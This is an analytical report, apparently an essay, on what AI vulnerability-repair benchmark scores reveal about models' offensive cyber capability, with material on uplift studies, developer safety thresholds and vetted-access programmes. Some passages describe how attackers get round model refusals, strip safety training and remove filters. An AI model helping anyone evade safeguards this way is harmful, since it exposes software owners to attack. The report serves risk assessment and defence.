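The last assumption fails for the file server, where the programmer copied the same lines into three handlers. An agent that recognises the mistake in one handler can search for the same lines elsewhere, so it will tend to find all three or none. If it always does, the attacker and the defender both succeed with probability d, and the attacker's advantage disappears. The table shows the effect for three sites with d = 0.6. In the middle row, the agent finds all or none in half of the cases, and the sites are independent in the other half:

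| How the sites are related | Attacker finds at least one | Defender finds all |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.936 | 0.216 |
| All or none in half of cases | 0.768 | 0.408 |
| Always all or none | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect. If an agent finds two sites with probability 0.95 each and the third with probability 0.1, its average is 0.67. The attacker succeeds 99.8% of the time and the defender 9%. If the agent found each site with probability 0.67, those rates would be 96% and 30%. This resembles Collinear AI's access-token task, where most of the leading agents missed only the undocumented path.

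Finding a site is also only the start of an attack. Let e be the chance that the agent can turn a flaw it has found into a working exploit, again independently for each site. The attacker then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − d × e)^k

For the file server, e is close to 1, because an attacker can steal the file with the same request that demonstrates the flaw. For the Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6's e was close to 0. With d = 0.6 and three sites, an attacker with e = 0.9 succeeds 90% of the time, but one with e = 0.1 succeeds only 17% of the time, less than the defender's 21.6% chance of finding every site. The defender's chance of fixing every site would be lower than 21.6%, since some patches fail. Defence is therefore harder than attack where flaws are easy to exploit, but it isn't always harder with memory errors in well-protected software.

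Multiplication can also work against the attacker, because a long attack requires every step to succeed. An agent that completes each step of a 32-step break-in 95% of the time, independently, would complete all 32 only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). Defenders may be able to interrupt the attack at any step. The attacker's advantage is therefore greatest in the search for a first way in, the part of an attack most closely related to a repair benchmark.

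### What to infer from high and low scores

A high repair score on a benchmark that gives no hints, such as CWE-bench, is evidence that a model can find flaws. Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of its attempts and probably found the injected flaw in at least those. The true share may be considerably higher, because a repair that fixes the flaw at only some of its sites scores zero, even though finding one site would have been enough for an attacker.

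A successful repair doesn't always show that the agent understood the flaw, because an agent can sometimes block an exploit by adding checks throughout the code, and CWE-bench doesn't penalise needless changes. The result also applies to injected flaws in open-source code that the agent can read, and may not carry over to a running system whose code is secret.

A high score with hints is weaker evidence, because an agent that starts with a crash report and a description of the flaw may have done little searching. Even a short hint can help a lot. BountyBench (Zhang et al.) reports that five agents detected vulnerabilities worth $5,855 in rewards with no hint, and $10,275 when they knew the CWE (the type of weakness). A few large rewards can make up most of such a total, so the increase is only a rough measure of the hint's effect.

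Scores from repair benchmarks that give the model hints are more relevant to attacks on servers that haven't yet installed a published fix. These attackers can read the advisory and the patch, which is about as much help as some repair benchmarks give. A model that repairs flaws well from such descriptions can probably also explain them to an attacker, but it may still be unable to write the exploit.

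A low repair score does not show that a model is unable to help attackers. A model can find a flaw but miss a second place where it occurs, break a feature while fixing it, run out of time or struggle with its editing tools. None of these failures would necessarily stop it from attacking. A low score can also greatly understate a model's ability to repair flaws. In BountyBench, a change of harness raised o3's repair rate from 35% to 90%.

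The same score can also conceal opposite strengths. Here are two invented models, each tested once on 100 repair tasks and once on attacks against the same flaws:

| Number of tasks, out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one flawed site | 95 | 55 |
| Found every flawed site | 80 | 52 |
| Repaired every site and kept the software working | 50 | 50 |
| Turned a flaw into a working exploit | 60 | 2 |

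Suppose two models each have a repair score of 50%. Model A finds almost every flaw but often breaks the software when trying to repair it. Model B finds far fewer flaws, almost always repairs the ones it finds, and hardly ever produces an attack. Model A would be much more useful to a criminal, but the repair score would not show this difference.

Some of the missing information is easy to get. Researchers could go through the failed attempts that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have published and count how often the agent found at least one flawed site. That count would distinguish Model A from Model B in their ability to find flaws, and would indicate help to attackers better than the pass rate does. The last row of the table still requires an attack test.

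### Refusals, effort and the model's best performance

Because refusals count as failures on CWE-bench, a safety filter can make a model look less capable than it is. The refusal rate limits how far the score can understate the model's ability. Suppose an agent passes 56% of its attempts and refuses 20%. Without refusals, it would pass between 56% (if it failed every attempt it had refused) and 76% (if it passed them all). If the refused tasks were as hard as the others, the pass rate would be 0.56/0.8 = 70%. CWE-bench doesn't report refusal rates, so readers can't do this calculation for its agents.

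Attackers can often get around refusals. In a study described below, half of the participants who had access to AI models met at least one refusal. Of those participants, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, so the refusals slowed them down. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can retrain it to refuse less, or remove a separate filter.

A test can also make a model look less capable than it is by limiting how much computing the model can use. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing the models used while they worked, so each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by about the same amount. The study found no level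 at which the gains stopped.

Based on its shorter tests, UK AISI similarly advises against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without the limit, success rates would be too high for the institute to reliably estimate the length of task a model can handle.

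Benchmark budgets are small compared with what a serious attacker could spend. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for just under $20,000. The whole November evaluation of CWE-bench cost about as much. The OpenBSD runs turned up several dozen problems and a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

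A company choosing a repair tool needs to know how the product usually performs with its filters on, at a price the company can afford. Risk assessors need to know the model's best performance, because an attacker can choose the harness, repeat failed attempts and keep whatever works. Testers can get closer to that best performance by removing the filters, trying several harnesses and raising the budget until the score stops improving. Popa and Flynn report that Google ran some of its tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber without safety guardrails.

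### What people achieve with and without a model

Uplift depends on what attackers can achieve without a model as well as with it, so even a perfect measurement of the model's attack skill would not be enough to determine uplift. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of attack tasks. Experts who already solve 85% without it may gain almost nothing except speed, while novices who solve 2% could gain up to 78 percentage points, provided that they can operate the model. An estimate of uplift therefore has to specify who the attackers are and what other tools they have.

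For its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied examples of high-impact attacks and worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step and how much AI could reduce it. By this measure, skill at one step can matter little. If finding a flaw accounts for 5% of the cost of an attack, a model that makes it free saves the attacker only 5%. The model helps much more if the attacker could not have found the flaw at any price.

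The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND, a non-profit research institution. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks.

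The uplift in completing whole chains was mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for participants with a technical background. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them the basic skills or the motivation to get started, rather than helping equally at every step.

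These results are weak evidence that uplift was small. With about 78 people in each group, the standard error of a difference in success rates can be as high as 8 percentage points, and larger within one skill level, so the trial could easily have missed a real uplift of 10 points. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI, which suggests that the 2025 models weren't enough to let novices complete them. But because nearly everyone failed these chains, their completion rates can't show whether AI helped in smaller ways.

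The results also went out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same team gave the challenges to Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze. In the original trial, participants had up to eight hours and used the models as chatbots.

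The second study had no human participants or control group, so it doesn't strictly measure uplift, but the first trial provides a rough baseline. If hardly any novices could complete the harder chains without AI, and anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete them, the uplift on those challenges is close to the maximum. Sperisen and colleagues saw a model build on progress that a different model had left on a target system, so at least one result may overstate what the model could do alone. They also note that the targets were passive and recommend testing agents against defenders who can detect and respond to attacks.

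A model that is relatively weak at attack by expert standards can still be a great help to a novice. Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. That was true of browser flaws, where its success rate at exploiting them was close to zero. But it also solved RAND's challenges, which had defeated most of the human participants.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a much larger comparison, a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. It included 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams without AI agents. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. With so many teams, the 27-point gap is too large to be due to chance. But teams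 were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those that did may have been more skilled or more determined to begin with, so the gap is not a reliable estimate of what AI added.

AI helps defenders too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) studied 58 people, 34 looking for phishing emails and 24 looking for signs of a network intrusion. Working with a language model led to fewer false alarms about emails and fewer missed intrusions. None of these studies asked people to repair code, so they can't show whether AI helps attackers more than it helps the people who fix software.

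### Can developers train a model for defence alone?

A high repair score would be less worrying if developers could improve repair without improving attack. Google comes closest to this position. In its announcement of Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, it says it has invested in fixing vulnerabilities from the start and prioritized this over offensive skills such as exploitation. The idea is reasonable, because developers can reward a model in training for fixing vulnerabilities completely and preserving the software's function, and attackers have little use for those skills.

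However, Google gives no exploitation score, so we can't tell from the announcement whether the model's attack skills stayed low. Other evidence suggests that they didn't. Google tuned the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to find, validate and patch vulnerabilities. According to Popa and Flynn, that model also found a memory error in one of Google's own services and wrote a fully reliable exploit for it that got past two standard protections. The security company Wiz found that the 3.8 version did better than other leading models on Wiz's internal benchmark of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). In practice, Google treats its repair model as dual use. It offers 3.8 Flash Cyber only to trusted defenders because the model has looser restrictions on security work.

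Carlini and colleagues think that patching and exploitation skills improve together. They say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from the same general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy that made the model better at patching.

The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is strong evidence that attack skills can appear without specific training, but weaker evidence that they must. General improvements would probably raise both repair and exploitation skills, so the jump doesn't show what narrow training in repair would do. A model can be much better at repair than at exploitation, as Opus 4.6 was, but the next model caught up in exploitation, which suggests that developers shouldn't count on such a gap lasting.

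While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber capabilities without weakening its other abilities. It released the model with filters that block high-risk requests, and security professionals can apply to use it for legitimate work. Digital Watch reports that Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on UK AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

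These scores can't show whether the training worked, because Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview in general and would probably have scored lower anyway. A proper comparison needs a version of Opus 4.7 without that training. Opus 4.7 still passed almost half of the expert-level tasks. It also repaired more bugs than the other two Claude models in Le and colleagues' tests, so the training evidently didn't ruin its repair skills.

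Other researchers object to the goal itself. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders need agents that can attack. Their case starts from the economics of crime. An attack is worth trying if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is the gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. For example, if an attempt costs $2 and a success brings in $5,000, the attacker makes a profit on average with any success rate above 0.04%, or one in 2,500. Agents that usually fail can therefore make it profitable to attack thousands of small targets that criminals used to ignore.

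Zhuo and colleagues also think safeguards in the model won't stop such attackers. Removing examples of exploits from the training data doesn't remove a model's ability to reason about code, and attackers can strip safety training from a model they run themselves. Defenders therefore need to know in advance which flaws an AI attacker would find and exploit. The P2Patch results, discussed in the section on verifiers, support part of this argument, since its attacking agent exposed many incomplete patches.

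The paper proposes three precautions. Developers would test each version of an attacking agent and restrict its release according to its skill. The agent would work only in isolated, audited copies of real systems. Its findings would become suggested patches, regression tests and training material for separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. Developers could release those separate agents widely.

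The third step depends on whether repair skill can be separated from attack skill, which is disputed. If the two rise together, an agent trained to find the causes of flaws will also be useful to attackers. If they can be separated, both the plan and Google's approach of prioritizing repair from the beginning are more plausible. Zhuo and colleagues' argument for using attacking agents in secure environments doesn't depend on the third step, and it is the more convincing half of their proposal.

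A controlled training experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train one copy of a model on repair and another on the same amount of ordinary programming, then test both on finding, repairing and exploiting the same unseen flaws, with filters off and generous budgets. If the repair-trained copy improved at repair but was no better than the other at finding or exploiting flaws, that would support the idea that a model can be trained for defence alone. If its attack scores rose as well, that would support Carlini and colleagues' view. A mixed result, with better finding but no better exploitation, might be the most informative, since both attackers and defenders need to find flaws.

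The researchers should then test whether a small amount of further training restores the missing attack skills. If it did, the separation would offer little protection once attackers had their own copy of the model. To test Zhuo and colleagues' proposal, the researchers should also train a third copy on an attacking agent's findings and check whether it repairs more flaws than the copy trained on repair alone.

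Google may already have most of what it needs for a first version of the experiment. Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber share a foundation, so running both without filters on a set of exploitation tasks would show whether the security version is also better at exploitation. This comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of training on repair, because Google also trained the security version to find flaws.

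## Using repair scores in decisions about release and access

AI developers have to decide who may use their models for security work, even though it's unclear whether repair skill can improve without attack skill. The thresholds that guide these decisions at OpenAI and Google describe attacks and don't formally include repair scores.

### What the developers' thresholds measure

OpenAI sets its levels in the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. Version 2 defines the High and Critical levels for cybersecurity without reference to repair. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

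In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High, as a precaution. The model's system card included results from capture-the-flag challenges, the attack benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, and simulated networks. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a newer model, based on test results and expert assessments. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold.

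A low repair score could not have ruled the capability out, since a model that fails at repair may still succeed at attack.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one critical capability level for cyber. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Because the level is defined by uplift, a repair benchmark can't show whether a model has reached it. Google instead tests specific attack scenarios and tries to give the model the tools and computing power that an attacker's system would probably have. Google assesses a model more closely once it crosses a lower alert threshold.

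Google also tracks a lower level, where the harm would be significant but not severe, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for cyber. A model that made moderately damaging cyberattacks easier could therefore stay below Google's only cyber level.

Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, what similar models are already public, and how often people have misused such models. Considering public models makes sense for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is available with weaker safeguards. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, calls the latest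 version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

The framework does discuss defence in its guidance on how well a company should protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Google recommends a moderate level of security for cyber, partly because automated defence could limit the harm from a theft. Repair scores are relevant to that argument, but fixes also have to reach users. Maintainers had repaired only 12.4% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported by November, so defenders may not be able to respond quickly enough.

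METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version, which Anthropic has since replaced, set no formal threshold for cyber attacks. Anthropic's researchers based their concern about Claude Mythos Preview on its working exploits and its ability to combine them. They did not use a repair score to measure the danger.

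| Developer | What it assesses | Main evidence | Role of repair scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ability to automate attacks (High) or to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems (Critical) | Attack tests and expert assessments | None in the definitions |
| Google | Extra harm from high-impact attacks | Tests of attack scenarios and estimates of how far AI cuts the cost of each step | None in the definition |
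| Anthropic, for Mythos Preview | Ability to write exploits and combine them | Firefox exploits and graded crashes | None in the assessment of danger |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) has a similar focus and discusses which safeguards are enough to reduce offensive risk. It is the industry group's first report on applying safety frameworks to a single type of risk.

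### What outside evaluators test

The UK AI Security Institute's published results on expert-level tasks and simulated network attacks are also about offensive ability. The institute doesn't report a repair score alongside them.

Kang lists the institute's US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), among the partners who received Zhu and colleagues' attack benchmark. This suggests CAISI is interested in exploitation, but it doesn't show which tests CAISI uses now or whether any cover repair.

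A simulated network attack should count for much more than a repair score in judging how dangerous a model is, because it tests whether the model can combine steps into a complete operation. But it can't measure how much defenders would lose if the developer withheld the model. An institute that wanted to weigh the danger against that loss would also need a repair test.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

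Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on 2 September 2026 and offered it only to vetted defenders. Its published evidence is strongest on finding and repairing flaws and weakest on what an attacker could do with the model.

The model's repair score on CWE-bench is 47.2%, and the leading competitor's is 47.8%. The gap is less than one task in 100, far too small to show which model is better. Google puts more weight on its model's much lower cost.

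In the text of its announcement, Google says the model beats much larger ones at finding flaws on CyberGym, but gives no score. SiliconANGLE reported 86.2%, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. That gap is about 36 tasks, fewer than the 110 in which Ding and Wu found mismatched flaws, so the lead is hard to interpret.

The set-up may also have differed between models. For the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, Google DeepMind (2026) let its CodeMender agent call the model up to five times before submitting one report, and took competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications. If Google did the same in September, the result shows what a cheap model can achieve with several calls, but not that it is more skilled than Mythos 5. Google also calls CyberGym a test of autonomous discovery, although agents normally receive a description of the flaw.

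Google reports a success rate above 70% on an internal test of finding flaws in 20 programming languages. The test would address CyberGym's narrow focus on C and C++, but outsiders can't check the result.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on the safety assessment of the previous version, 3.7 Flash. That version's card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), states that the model reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. The 3.8 Flash card says that 3.8 Flash is also unlikely to reach the critical level, because it has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the areas the framework covers. The 3.8 Flash card doesn't mention the Cyber version.

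This is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, which credits large gains in coding and reasoning partly to rigorous cybersecurity training. The two versions share the foundation that this training improved. The training may have improved repair and left attack skills almost unchanged, as Google intended, or the comparison with 3.7 Flash may have missed an increase in attack skills. The card gives no cyber scores that would help decide between these explanations.

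Google's framework allows it to skip a full assessment for low-risk releases, such as releases to a small number of trusted testers. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) reports more than 650 participating partners, which doesn't seem like a small number. But Google doesn't say that it used this exemption, and it may have assessed the Cyber version without publishing the result.

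The stated reason for limiting access is that the Cyber version has looser safeguards. Google released ordinary 3.8 Flash to the public with stricter ones, so it gave different users different safeguards on the same foundation. This is a sensible way to handle dual use, and it doesn't depend on the repair score being high or low. Judging whether Google drew the line in the right place would require at least the following:

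- The model's success rate at writing exploits, with safeguards off and a generous budget. This would test Google's claim to have put fixing before exploitation.
- The requests that the Cyber version still refuses, and how easily a user can get around those refusals.
- A separate assessment of the Cyber version against the alert threshold and the critical level.
- The same tests on ordinary 3.8 Flash, to show what the security version adds for defenders and for attackers.

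### Newer models with similar repair scores

By the end of November, newer models had much higher CWE-bench scores. Google DeepMind published the following results for Gemini 4 Carbon and three other models:

| Model | CWE-bench (%) | ExploitGym (%) | SEC-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.0 | 54.8 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.0 | 42.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.0 | 42.4 | 85.4 |
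| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0 | 34.5 | Not reported |

The repair scores are within 4 points of each other, while the scores on ExploitGym, a test of exploitation, differ by more than 20. Someone who saw only the CWE-bench column would have no reason to treat Carbon differently from Opus 5.5.

The ExploitGym gap may not reflect skill alone. The table doesn't give refusal rates, and Opus 5.5 did much better on Vals AI's CyberBench, probably in a version with fewer restrictions. Google also chose the benchmarks, and its own model leads on all three.

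Models with similar scores can be treated differently. Astra and Argon are level on repair and almost level on exploitation, but OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, while Google sells Argon to ordinary subscribers, with safeguards against harmful requests. Both companies may be right, since they use different definitions and safeguards, but a reader can't work out a model's risk category from these two benchmarks.

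Google announced Carbon five days before Collinear AI announced the larger CWE-bench, so these are probably scores on the original 100 tasks. If so, the best score on those tasks rose from about 47% to 71% in eight weeks. Most of the increase would then come from better models or harnesses, unless Collinear AI changed the verifiers during that time. A release rule based on a fixed CWE-bench score would have gone out of date within those eight weeks.

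Google's later results for Gemini 4 Neon use the larger version. Neon scored 70.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 67.1%, a gap that chance could easily explain. On WebExploitBench, an attack benchmark, Neon scored 51.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 37.1%.

### How to judge a model

Anyone judging a model needs to decide beforehand what each result would mean, because otherwise it's too easy to explain away an inconvenient score. The tests below would support a decision about release, but a company that only wants to buy a repair tool can stop after the second step.

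1. **Test repair at two hint levels.** Use private tasks with newly injected flaws. In one run, give the agent only a description of the software, as CWE-bench does. In the other, also give it the location and type of the flaw. A model that does well only in the second run can write patches but has trouble finding flaws.
2. **Use a strict verifier and read some of the patches.** The verifier should try hidden variants of the attack and check that harmless requests still get the right answers. People should then review a random sample of passing patches. If a model passes 67% of its attempts and reviewers reject 10 of 50 passing patches, the estimated rate of correct repairs is 67% × 0.8 ≈ 54%. The sample is small, so the 20% error rate has a standard error of nearly 6 points.
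3. **Run an attack test on the same flaws.** Use the same harness and give the attacker the same information. The goal should be a real gain, such as reading a protected file, rather than a crash.
4. **Repeat both tests with and without safeguards.** Ordinary users get the model with safeguards, but an attacker may get past them or steal the weights. Record refusals separately, and increase the budget until the score stops rising. Outsiders usually can't switch the safeguards off, so their attack score is only a lower limit on the model's ability.
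5. **Compare the results with what attackers already have.** Give the attack tasks to people with existing tools, and to similar people who also have the model. If there's no time for a trial, at least run the best model already available to the public.

A model can fail many test attacks and still be useful to a criminal. An agent with a 3% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In the earlier example of $2 attacks on small targets, the criminal profits at any success rate above 0.04%. Testers would need to see about 7,500 failures in a row to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. They can rarely show that a model is useless for attacks on many small targets, so they should compare its cost and success rate with those of existing tools.

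The table shows which release and access decisions each combination of repair and attack results would support. There is no agreed threshold for a high score. A repair score could reasonably count as high if the model saves reviewers more work than it creates, and an attack score if the model clearly improves on what the relevant attackers can already use.

| Repair without hints | Attack, safeguards off | Attack, safeguards on | What the results support |
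|---|---|---|---|
| High | Not tested | Not tested | Use as a repair tool by people who already have access; no conclusion about wider release |
| High | Low | Low | General release, with new tests after each major update |
| High | High | Low, even after serious attempts to get round the safeguards | General release with safeguards; looser version for vetted defenders |
| High | High | High | Vetted defenders only, or no release until the safeguards improve |
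| Low | High | Low, even after serious attempts to get round the safeguards | General release only if other uses justify the risk; little reason to offer defenders a looser version |
| Low | High | High | No release outside controlled testing |
| Low | Low | Low | No cyber reason to withhold it, but little value for repair |

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, it should base the decision on the scores measured with safeguards off, because users can remove the safeguards. The developer also can't withdraw a published model if later tests reveal a new skill.

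On the published evidence, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber belongs in the first row, since Google hasn't released results from a paired attack test. Google may have private results that put it in the third or fourth row. Either row would fit Google's decision to offer the Cyber version only to vetted defenders.

The table also includes repair because two models with equal attack scores may deserve different decisions if only one of them helps defenders. A good repair score should not lower the estimate of a model's danger, but it should be weighed against that danger as evidence of what defenders would lose without access.

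### Access for vetted defenders

Google distributes its less restricted models through the Fairwind Program, which it launched together with 3.8 Flash Cyber. It gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose software many others depend on. Flynn argues that early access gives these groups an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar capabilities.

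Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners can't share or resell access, and can give it only to internal teams that work on cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing. Each user needs a separate login with protection against phishing, and the partner must track what employees do. Partners can use the model for simulated attacks, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and malware analysis if the purpose is defence or academic research.

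These rules seem to allow more than Google's first pilot did. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (2026) reported in July that the earlier model ran only inside CodeMender. A Google spokesperson said this restriction made it easier to allow defensive work and block other cyber activity. Fairwind partners can use CodeMender but don't appear to be required to. If they can also use the model directly, Google relies less on technical limits and more on vetting, contracts and monitoring.

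That gives defenders the freedom they need to run legitimate tests that look like attacks, but it also creates more ways for access to leak. Suppose each of 650 organisations independently had a 0.1% chance per year of letting a criminal use its account. The chance of this happening at least once in a year would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 48%. The 0.1% is invented, but the example shows why carefully vetting each partner doesn't by itself make a large programme safe. Google can at least close a misused account, whereas it couldn't cut off access to published weights.

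The head start can also be short. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reported on 29 October that Google was giving Carbon to vetted defenders first. By the end of November, Google's model page listed an announcement that Carbon was "now available", so the head start probably lasted about a month at most. Between May and November, maintainers fixed about 23 a week of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported. At that rate they would fix roughly 100 in a month, and more than 4,000 were waiting. Companies that repair their own systems may be faster because they don't have to wait for volunteer maintainers, but they still have to review and install each patch.

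Selective access also leaves some defenders out. Software maintainers can apply for Google's specialised model, but Google tells applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team. This is easy for a bank that is already a customer and harder for a volunteer who maintains a small library, even if thousands of companies use that library. Google also wants to sell cloud services, which gives it another reason to organise access this way. Any Cloud customer can use CodeMender with Google's public models, which helps smaller organisations but doesn't give them the specialised model.

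iMagazine's *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026), a Polish opinion column, raises a political objection too, arguing that governments are giving big technology companies control of state infrastructure because they have no alternative. The column offers little evidence that Google would abuse this position, but a government that relies on one company's model to repair its systems could lose that help if the company changed its terms or withdrew the model. Using several suppliers and keeping staff who can review patches would reduce the risk.

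A more basic objection, which follows from Zhuo and colleagues' point about attackers who run their own models, is that vetting doesn't reach those attackers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within 10 points of the leader on the November version of CWE-bench at a small fraction of the cost. This suggests that cheap models are not far behind at finding and repairing flaws, though it isn't evidence that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can write exploits. If open-weight models also catch up at exploitation, vetting will no longer keep that capability from attackers, and defenders outside the programmes will be the ones who most need access.
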